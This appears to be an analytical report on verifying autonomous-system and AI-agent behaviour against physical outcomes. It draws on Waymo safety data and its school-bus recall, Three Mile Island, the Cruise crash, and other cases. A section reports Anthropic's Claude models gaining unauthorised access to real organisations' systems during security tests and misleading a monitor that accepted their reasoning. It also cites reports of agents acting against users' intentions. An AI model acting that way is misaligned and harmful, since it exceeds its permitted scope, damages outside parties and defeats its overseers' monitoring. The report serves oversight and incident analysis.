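3. It calculates a human rate from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the same counties, using only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road in the comparison. Freeways are excluded.
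4. It adjusts for the reporting threshold. Waymo must report even minor damage, but NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of human injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
5. It matches the location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive.

The unit of counting matters as much as any of these steps. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is. A hospital could make a similar mistake by comparing an agent's errors per prescription with a doctor's errors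 per patient.

The correction for unreported injuries is uncertain. Removing it would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74 per cent lower.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of Waymo's main cities gets much snow, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. That average is a sensible benchmark for city officials who want to know whether Waymo makes their streets safer than they are now. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver would need a different benchmark, and no public data exist to build one.

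### The latest figures

The table covers all miles to June 2026. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals assume that the human rate is known exactly and that crashes are independent.

| Crash type | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
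| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |

These differences are too large for chance to explain, and the remaining flaws in the benchmark would have to be enormous to cancel them. The figures include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault. The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, but 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, also compares crashes by type, over the first 56.7 million miles.

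Some of the city figures are much weaker evidence than they appear to be. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 on average over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

Insurance claims provide a partial check. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a benchmark based on more than 500,000 claims against human drivers. Waymo had nine property-damage claims, compared with 78 expected from the benchmark, a reduction of 88 per cent (interval 78 to 95). It had two bodily-injury claims, compared with 26 expected, a reduction of 92 per cent (interval 72 to 99). The intervals rest on the same assumptions as those in the table. When the comparison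 was with drivers of the newest cars, which usually have better safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

People who are hit have a financial reason to file a claim, so this record depends less on what the company chooses to notice. But claims also reflect who seems liable, so they aren't an exact measure of crashes. Both injury claims were still open at the time, and Waymo helped write the study.

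### Company data, rare deaths and new software

Waymo publishes the identifier of each crash it counts, which lets researchers repeat the calculation from NHTSA's files. They still have to take the mileage from Waymo and rely on its crash reports being complete. In 2023 its competitor Cruise gave a seriously incomplete account of a crash. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get one. Only three serious-injury crashes are on record, so two more would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 per cent.

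The comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data leave out such vehicles too. If a driver swerved around a badly stopped Waymo and hit a tree, the crash would not count. The comparison also leaves out harm without a crash, such as the harm from a self-driving car blocking an ambulance after a shooting in Austin (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

A company's account can also contain a debatable comparison. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that its model predicted an attentive human would have hit the child at 14. The comparison assumes both drivers start in the same situation, but a careful person might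 already have slowed down outside a school with children about. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough.

Deaths are still too rare to compare with confidence. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's record includes at least one. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries, which gives a usable sample but doesn't show the death rate.

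Pooling the miles also hides the effects of software changes. Waymo's previous release covered 220.6 million miles to March 2026. Subtracting it from the June figures leaves about 27 injury crashes in the newest 50.7 million miles, compared with 161 for human drivers over the same distance. This is approximate because Waymo's data and methods change between updates (Waymo, 2025). On these numbers, the latest quarter was as good as the earlier record. But if new software had doubled the injury crashes in that quarter, the cumulative reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen only from 82 to about 80 per cent, while the reduction for the quarter alone would have fallen from 83 to 66 per cent. Anyone monitoring an agent that changes often should therefore ask for results by version.

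### The school-bus recall

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A car that passes the bus anyway usually hits nobody, so most of these violations don't appear in crash statistics, however dangerous they are.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while its stop arm was still out.

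A video from Atlanta made the problem public. On 22 September a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency had only one incident on file, but it judged that there had very likely been others because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

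The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses that film vehicles passing the stop arm. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, no bus driver had reported a Waymo. The district found the violations only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review its video.

Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it wrote to Austin ISD, the school district, that updates were in place. The district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, the car drove past a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

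Those five violations show that the assurance was premature, though they don't prove that the fix failed, since some of the cars may not yet have received it. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. On 24 November, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had stopped, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused to suspend service during those hours (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

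Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It owned all of them and had already updated them. The recall report lists 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. But Austin ISD recorded the 20th case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo updated the last car. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

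The August release also may not explain all the earlier cases. Atlanta's schools told Blad about nine violations since May 2025, and if the first was in May, that release can't have caused it.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

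Changing the car's priorities could not have prevented this, because the software had stopped and a person gave it the wrong answer. An operator who adds human approval to an agent needs to test the approvals too, with the images and time limits the approver will have in operation.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports another violation on 25 March. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the incident total is confidential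 and that the query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

### Did the fix work?

Waymo replied to the query that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has had no citations since March. It had earlier told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week, and that it was confident they did better than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*).

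The fix appears to have reduced violations in Austin without eliminating them. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, then five in the seven and a half weeks to 12 January, or about 0.7 a week, although the winter holiday accounts for part of the drop. NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the update is also consistent with an improvement, because the period after the update is much longer than the period between the faulty release and the fix, and Waymo's mileage grew over that time.

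Nobody has published a rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met one, which would supply the denominator. Without that number, "no citations since March" is hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to have seen or filmed the car.

The district's comparison has a similar weakness. Its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 per cent of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. But one driver encounters far fewer buses than a whole fleet does, so Waymo's repeat violations don't prove that its cars are worse than people. The violations do show that correcting a fleet is different from correcting a person, because every car runs the same software and a citation changes nothing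 until engineers find and fix the cause.

### What each record covered

Waymo's statement that every affected car had the update may well have been true, but it was a claim about enforcement, at the start of the chain. The cameras recorded the effect, which is the fifth link.

| Record | Made by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall report | Waymo | The new rule was installed in every affected car |
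| Remote-assistance exchange | Waymo's staff and software | Someone gave the car the answer that led it to proceed |
| Bus-camera video | School district | The car passed the stop arm |
| Crash report | Waymo, for NHTSA | Someone was hurt or something was damaged |

The outcome that matters is whether a child is hurt, and none of the known school-bus violations involved a collision. But a few dozen violations are too few to establish that the collision rate is low. Waymo argues, perhaps correctly, that the lack of collisions was not just luck, because its cars could still use their sensors to detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

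The cameras are a good example of independent measurement because Waymo could neither supply nor alter the video. They also didn't depend on anyone predicting this fault, since the district had installed them to catch human drivers. But they cover only the buses that carry them, and their video doesn't show why a car moved. Finding the conflict between the two rules required Waymo's internal records, and finding the wrong answer from Michigan required the exchange with the assistant.

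### The operating domain as a safeguard

The vehicle industry calls the operating domain the *operational design domain*. In NHTSA's information request, it can include limits on weather, geography, time of day and types of road. The domain limits the conclusions that crash figures can support. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas with little snow, so it provides little evidence about driving on motorways or in a Minneapolis winter.

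An operator can also narrow the domain when it discovers a fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road and drove into it at reduced speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that, on the same day, the company began using weather controls and map changes to exclude places and times with a high risk of such flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and the permanent remedy was still in development. Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that another recall took nearly 4,000 cars off freeways.

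A restriction like this is quicker to introduce than new driving behaviour and easier to check. If cars may not operate near bus stops before 9:30, their location records can show whether any did. The flood restriction is harder to get right because it depends on weather data.

The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction, by time of day. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down when there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. In Waymo's defense, if its injury figures are right, replacing its trips with human-driven ones for eight hours a day could cause more injuries than it prevents. But Waymo could have kept its cars away from only those streets with active bus stops. Its decision to keep operating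 would have been easier to defend if it had published a limit beforehand.

### Safety cases that continue in service

UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case covering the vehicle, its operating domain, its maintenance and the people who support it. The developer has to justify its own limits because the standard doesn't prescribe a test or a permitted crash rate. An independent assessor then checks the safety case.

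UL 4600 requires developers to check the safety case against performance on the road using *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. For the claim "the car stays stopped while a school bus has its arm out", the indicator might be violations per 10,000 encounters, counted from bus cameras where they exist. If the count crosses the threshold, the claim is false as written, even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer must correct the vehicle or the argument. With such an indicator, Waymo would have had to set a limit on violations before the first one occurred. Compliance with UL 4600 is voluntary in the United States.

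The UN's vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, which include EU members, Britain and Japan but not the United States. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person sits ready to take over. The manufacturer must show an approval authority how it manages safety, and must also monitor the cars in use and report critical incidents.

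A broader regulation would extend this approach to driverless vehicles. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring and reporting in service. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote by its parent forum in June. Countries have about six months to object after a successful vote, so the regulation cannot take effect before early 2027.

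US federal law has no equivalent approval step for driving software, although some states require permits. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when it finds a defect. Its questions to Waymo are a useful list for anyone monitoring an agent. For each incident, it asked for the exact software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, when the car requested remote help, and how Waymo first learned of the event. It also asked for video starting at least 30 seconds before each possible violation, and for every relevant design change across the fleet since March 2020. A hospital could ask the supplier of a prescribing agent for much the same information, but they would have to agree on this before installation, because the supplier can't later provide software versions or recordings it didn't keep.

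## What incident investigations show

NHTSA asked Waymo the sort of questions that investigators ask after any accident. When software or instruments have misled people, the most important questions are what the system reported, what was physically true, which independent observation revealed the difference, and what changed afterwards. The best-documented answers come from an accident that involved no AI.

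### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania kept its cooling water under high pressure to stop it boiling. A relief valve was designed to open if the pressure rose too far and close when it fell. Early on 28 March 1979, several pumps failed, the pressure rose and the valve opened. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

A light on the control panel led the operators to assume the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Sending the command is the second link in the rooftop tank's chain, and the operators took it as proof of the fifth. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the cooling water escaped through the valve and a drain line.

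The plant had installed this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, because operators needed to know the valve's position, but the light didn't measure it.

Other instruments registered the leak independently, but the operators couldn't easily tell a dangerous reading from an ordinary one. The pipe below the valve reached 285 °F, and an emergency procedure gave 200 °F as a sign that the valve was open. But a slight leak had kept the pipe hot before the accident, so the operators were used to readings of almost 200 °F. An alarm for water collecting in the reactor building sounded after about ten minutes, but it was one of more than 100 early alarms, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind.

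The water level in a tank connected to the reactor also misled the operators. It rose at first because pumps were adding water faster than the valve released it and the water was expanding as it heated. The operators took the high level to mean that the whole system was full, and within about five minutes they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Steam then began to form in the reactor and pushed more water into the tank, so the level rose further and seemed to confirm that the system was full. The commission concluded that full emergency cooling would have prevented the damage to the core even with the valve stuck open. At 6:22 a.m. someone finally closed a backup valve. Witnesses disagreed about who suggested it, and one operator testified that they had run out of other ideas.

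Afterwards the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called for control rooms to show the position of relief and safety valves. The power industry's research institute, EPRI, evaluated sensors that detect the noise of steam flowing through a valve. These sensors respond to the flow itself, so they would still work if the command, motor or panel light gave a misleading indication of the valve's position.

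### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

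*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's software had recorded a side impact, although the woman was underneath the car. Exponent also found an error about the car's own location, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

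Exponent found no hardware or software that had broken down. The car detected a collision, chose a manoeuvre meant to make a stopped car safer, and began it. An enforcement record of that decision could have been valid.

The car's own side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person. The car stopped early because it detected a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote assistants in Arizona received live video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her should need a person's approval before it moves again. This seems right, because the assistants could not prevent a movement that began before they were connected.

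A second gap was between what Cruise knew and what it told regulators. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024), shows that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video, which was accurate, and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging.

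On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise acknowledged that this omission was part of the reason. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

### Anthropic's security tests

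In 2026, Anthropic was measuring how well its Claude models could carry out cyberattacks, using fictional targets built by an outside partner. In the instructions, the people running the test wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. A configuration error had left the test machines connected, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that uncovered three incidents nobody had noticed at the time. Anthropic began the review only after its competitor OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had not detected anything.

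The review had also missed an incident from January. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it said they were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own accounts of what they believed.

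The most serious case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model one piece of evidence from the run at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

The same reasoning also misled a monitor that Anthropic later tested on the incident record. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, and about half when researchers removed the reasoning but left the instructions, commands and results. This was a shared-evidence failure, because the monitor had accepted the agent's description of the world.

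Some monitors should still see the agent's reasoning. In another of the incidents, the monitor probably succeeded only because the model had noticed the harm and mentioned it in its reasoning. An operator could run one check with the reasoning and one without, and investigate if either raises an alarm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for these tests. Testers should confirm that the environment is isolated before each evaluation, and a monitor should stop any run that exceeds its permitted scope. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. The old wording was false when the environment was misconfigured, but the instruction still applies in that case.

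Anthropic has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It thinks it was a mistake to remove some training exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible. Removing them probably contributed to the behaviour.

### The school in Minab

Much less is known about the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during that war.

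The causes are in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The public evidence firmly answers only one of the four questions, that of what was physically true. The building was a school with children in it. The evidence doesn't establish what Maven displayed about the site, how old that information was, or what the people who approved the strike checked.

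It is also unclear whether Maven acted as an AI agent in this case. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The three reported causes would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a second reviewer using the same file would probably have made the same mistake. The remedy would be a recent, separate observation of the site. If someone had the right information and others ignored it, better data alone would not have helped. If the cause was over-reliance on AI, the remedy would concern how much time and authority the reviewers had. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, so this average doesn't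 show how long anyone spent on the school.

More than one of these causes may have contributed. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, engineers can treat the case as a reason to check the age of targeting data, but not as proof that a particular program failed.

### Estimating a rate from one case

One accident, like one failed laboratory run, shows that a failure can happen but little about how often. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, American nuclear plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years. With a 95 per cent interval, that record is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one accident in about 72 reactor-years to one in about 16,000. Even this range is unreliable, because people chose to calculate it after an accident had happened.

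The commission had a better source for the accident rate in a 1974 reactor safety study, which had already estimated how often equipment failures and human errors would combine to cause various accidents. By those estimates, the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within its first 400 reactor-years. The investigation added a detailed account of how the accident happened.

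Investigators can estimate an error rate from a collection of incident reports, though imperfectly. In 1985 the NRC considered whether staff could use control-room lights to confirm the position of emergency cooling valves, or had to inspect the valves themselves. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications (BWR) Section 4.5.1* (1986) allowed staff to use the lights, because a search of plants' event reports had found few wrong indications. Such a search finds only errors that somebody noticed and reported. A separate rule partly fills this gap by requiring plants to compare each indicator with its valve at least once every two years. A hospital could check an agent's "dose delivered" message against the pump in the same way.

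The number of AI incidents is harder to interpret. In May 2026, METR published a report documenting 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. We can't calculate a rate from those cases without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. If a later report listed 88, the agents might be behaving worse, or companies might be using more of them or watching them more closely.

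Investigators can restart an AI model from a chosen point in the record and see what it does next, which they can't do with a power plant. In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the fact that its internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers later reran the model from points in that record, it usually continued the attack. The good outcome may therefore have been luck, which investigators could not have learned from a single record.

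These reruns are limited because another model has to invent the responses of the outside systems, and the earlier part of the record may push the agent towards repeating its behaviour. Anthropic also built simulated versions of the test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, and the company doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. The results are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often an operator's agent would fail.

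### Hindsight

Warnings are easier to recognise after an accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The water level rose as the pressure fell, and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and staff closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident had no serious consequences. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could uncover the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do.

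This was a serious failure to share a lesson, but the memo stands out more now than it did in 1978, when the NRC was receiving large amounts of operating data and had no systematic way to look for patterns in it. Anyone who proposes a rule that would have caught the Davis-Besse warning should also count how many harmless reports it would have flagged.

The Cruise investigations raise a similar problem. If the car had braked 0.78 seconds before the impact, when the woman entered its lane, it would have avoided her completely. Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track her through the first collision, while Exponent accepted that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. Koopman points out that almost five seconds before the impact, the car's predictions of where the woman and the other car were going were consistent with a collision, but the software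 didn't account for that possibility.

That is a strong criticism of the design, since it depends on information the car had at the time. How the car should respond is still unclear, because braking suddenly for every pedestrian in a neighbouring lane could cause other crashes. Engineers would need to test a new braking rule on ordinary journeys as well as on a reconstruction of this one.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) defines a silent failure as a system authorising an action when the true situation makes it unsafe or the available evidence is insufficient. An investigator can judge whether the evidence was sufficient without knowing how the event ended, which helps to separate bad decisions from bad luck. Cruise's car had hit something, had intermittently been tracking a pedestrian just beforehand, and had no reliable evidence of where she was. Its decision to drive on therefore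 rested on insufficient evidence, and would have done so even if she had been thrown clear.

### Who controls the evidence

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors. But its clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and it didn't interview the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. It could not determine conclusively which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles, and the cars' safety was outside its remit. Smith (2024) observes that Quinn Emanuel's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

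The report still has value despite these gaps because it includes findings that embarrassed the client, and such admissions are usually more credible than statements that help the client. The missing material matters more for questions the client had less reason to pursue, such as GM's part in the response.

Anthropic's account has a similar weakness, since the company chose the searches, designed the experiments and published its own conclusions. It has been unusually open about correcting itself, and has agreed to let METR investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and confidential records. METR had set out in July the questions an outside investigation of such incidents should answer and the access it might need. An investigator who depends on a company's invitation may still hesitate to publish findings that could end the arrangement. A regulator with a legal right to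 the records would be in a stronger position.

Publicity also distorts the sample. People learned of the Cruise crash because a woman was badly hurt on a city street. Anthropic's incidents might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. Most collections of cases probably omit failures that leave no visible damage or whose victims don't know software was involved. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them can therefore appear less safe than one that doesn't look.

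Even a thorough investigation depends on existing records. At Three Mile Island, a large amount of data survived because the reactor's manufacturer had installed a temporary recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. The NRC did not require plants to have one.

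## How to compare enforcement records with physical outcomes

An operator who wants to compare an agent's records with physical results has to arrange the measurements beforehand instead of relying on a recorder that happens to be there. The operator also has to decide what will count as agreement.

### Success, effect and conclusion

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether a tool reported success, what the action changed, and what conclusion the evidence supports. In the paper's example, an agent has to widen the coolant channels in a battery's cold plate from 1.5 to 1.6 millimetres. The design program may save the file and report success while the width is still 1.5. Even if the width has changed, a later simulation may use the old shape and produce a report that looks sound but describes the wrong design. Reading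 the width back from the saved file would reveal the first error but not the second.

Evidence can also be complete when the result is bad. In one simulation with weak coolant flow, the plate reached 74.85 °C against a limit of 40 °C. Wang and colleagues recorded the evidence as COMPLETE and the engineering judgment as FAIL. A manager who saw only "verification complete" might mistake it for a pass.

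The most instructive result is a mistake in the study's own audit. Agents committed 49 designs, and an audit script passed 48. Eighteen of the 49 were mounting brackets, and the design records showed that the change had not preserved the mounting interface on any of them. The script still passed 17 of these. It failed the other one for the wrong reason, because it treated the distance a hole had moved as the hole's distance from the plate's edge. Separately, the software that supplied design facts to the gate always reported the mounting as a match, whatever the record contained.

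After Wang and colleagues corrected that software, it flagged all 18 brackets and passed one sound bracket. The episode shows that a comparison can fail because two programs interpret the same number differently. The researchers calculated the hole positions from design records and didn't measure the finished shapes, so their results don't establish how many of the 49 designs were unusable.

### Achieved, not achieved or unknown

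A check on a physical effect needs three possible results. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) describes an agent that compares images from before and after each action. If the agent tries to turn off a tap, the action counts as a success if the water has stopped and a failure if it is still running. If the images don't show which happened, the result is ambiguous and the outcome stays unconfirmed.

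Treating "unknown" as success lets the next step rely on an action that may not have happened. An agent that treats it as failure may repeat the action without checking whether the first attempt worked, which risks the double dose in the pump example from Li and colleagues.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) measured how much checking before each retry reduces duplicate actions. In a software simulation, an agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, while the system sometimes lost replies or displayed old data. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried after errors without checking duplicated an action in 72 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent when it checked before each retry. On a second task, recording invoices, checking reduced duplicates from 76 to 20 per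 cent.

Each figure comes from only 25 runs, but the differences are large. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that checked and retried, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check. Some of the remaining duplicates may be due to checks that read old data and so missed an action that had already happened.

The agent's permissions have to follow the same logic. In He and Yu's *KedgeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling agents' changes to company infrastructure, each permission works once, like a grant in EBL-Core. If the reply is lost, the system records the outcome as Unknown and the permission stays used up. A later observation can confirm the change only if it carries identifiers from that attempt, because finding a device in the expected state doesn't show which command put it there.

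He and Yu require evidence of what the first attempt did and protection against a delayed effect before anyone issues a new permission. They have tested this only with a mock target and leave parts of the recovery process to future work. If the outcome on a real machine is "unknown", the system should observe again, call a person, or move to a safe state that the designers have already chosen.

### A procedure for the comparison

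The following procedure is a synthesis. Its parts come from different works, none of which tests the whole sequence.

1. Write the enforcement claim and the outcome claim separately, as Wang and colleagues and Toraman do. The enforcement claim should name the version of the rule that applied at the time. *CATP* (2026), a scheme for authorising agents' actions, copies the rule's hash from the record made at the moment of decision, so a later edit to the policy file can't change it.
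2. Name an independent measurement for each claim. Xia's smart meters did this for an outcome. For enforcement, something other than the gate has to record what reached the device.
3. Fix the tolerance, time window and decision rule before seeing the results, as Penkov and colleagues did when they chose an acceptance limit for their mirrors.
4. Match the records in both directions. Looking for the effect of every approved command finds commands that did nothing. Looking for the command behind every measured change finds actions that bypassed the gate. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) keeps unmatched records in a separate count of missing outcomes so that they don't silently disappear from the results.
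5. Investigate every mismatch. Wang and colleagues first check that both records concern the same object, units and period, then keep several explanations open until an observation rules them out.
6. Retest after any change to the agent, gate, device or sensor. Srivastava's table of dependencies can help decide which evidence is still valid.

### An invented vaccine store

Suppose an agent controls a clinic's refrigerator, which must keep vaccines at 2 to 8 °C. The clinic and its data are invented. The gate permits setpoints from 3 to 7 °C. For 4 March, the clinic makes two claims:

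- Enforcement: the refrigerator had no setpoint outside 3 to 7 °C.
- Outcome: the vaccines stayed between 2 and 8 °C.

To check the first claim, a recorder reads the refrigerator's setpoint every minute through an account that neither the agent nor the gate can use. To check the second, a separate battery-powered logger measures the temperature among the vaccines every minute. It is accurate to 0.3 °C, which leads to this decision rule:

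| Logger reading | True temperature | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 7.7 °C | Within the limits | Achieved |
| Below 1.7 or above 8.3 °C | Outside the limits | Not achieved |
| Anything else, or no reading | Could be either | Unknown |

The outcome claim for the day is achieved only if every minute passes. A single confirmed failure makes the day "not achieved", even if other minutes are unknown. Wang and colleagues also give confirmed violations priority over unknowns.

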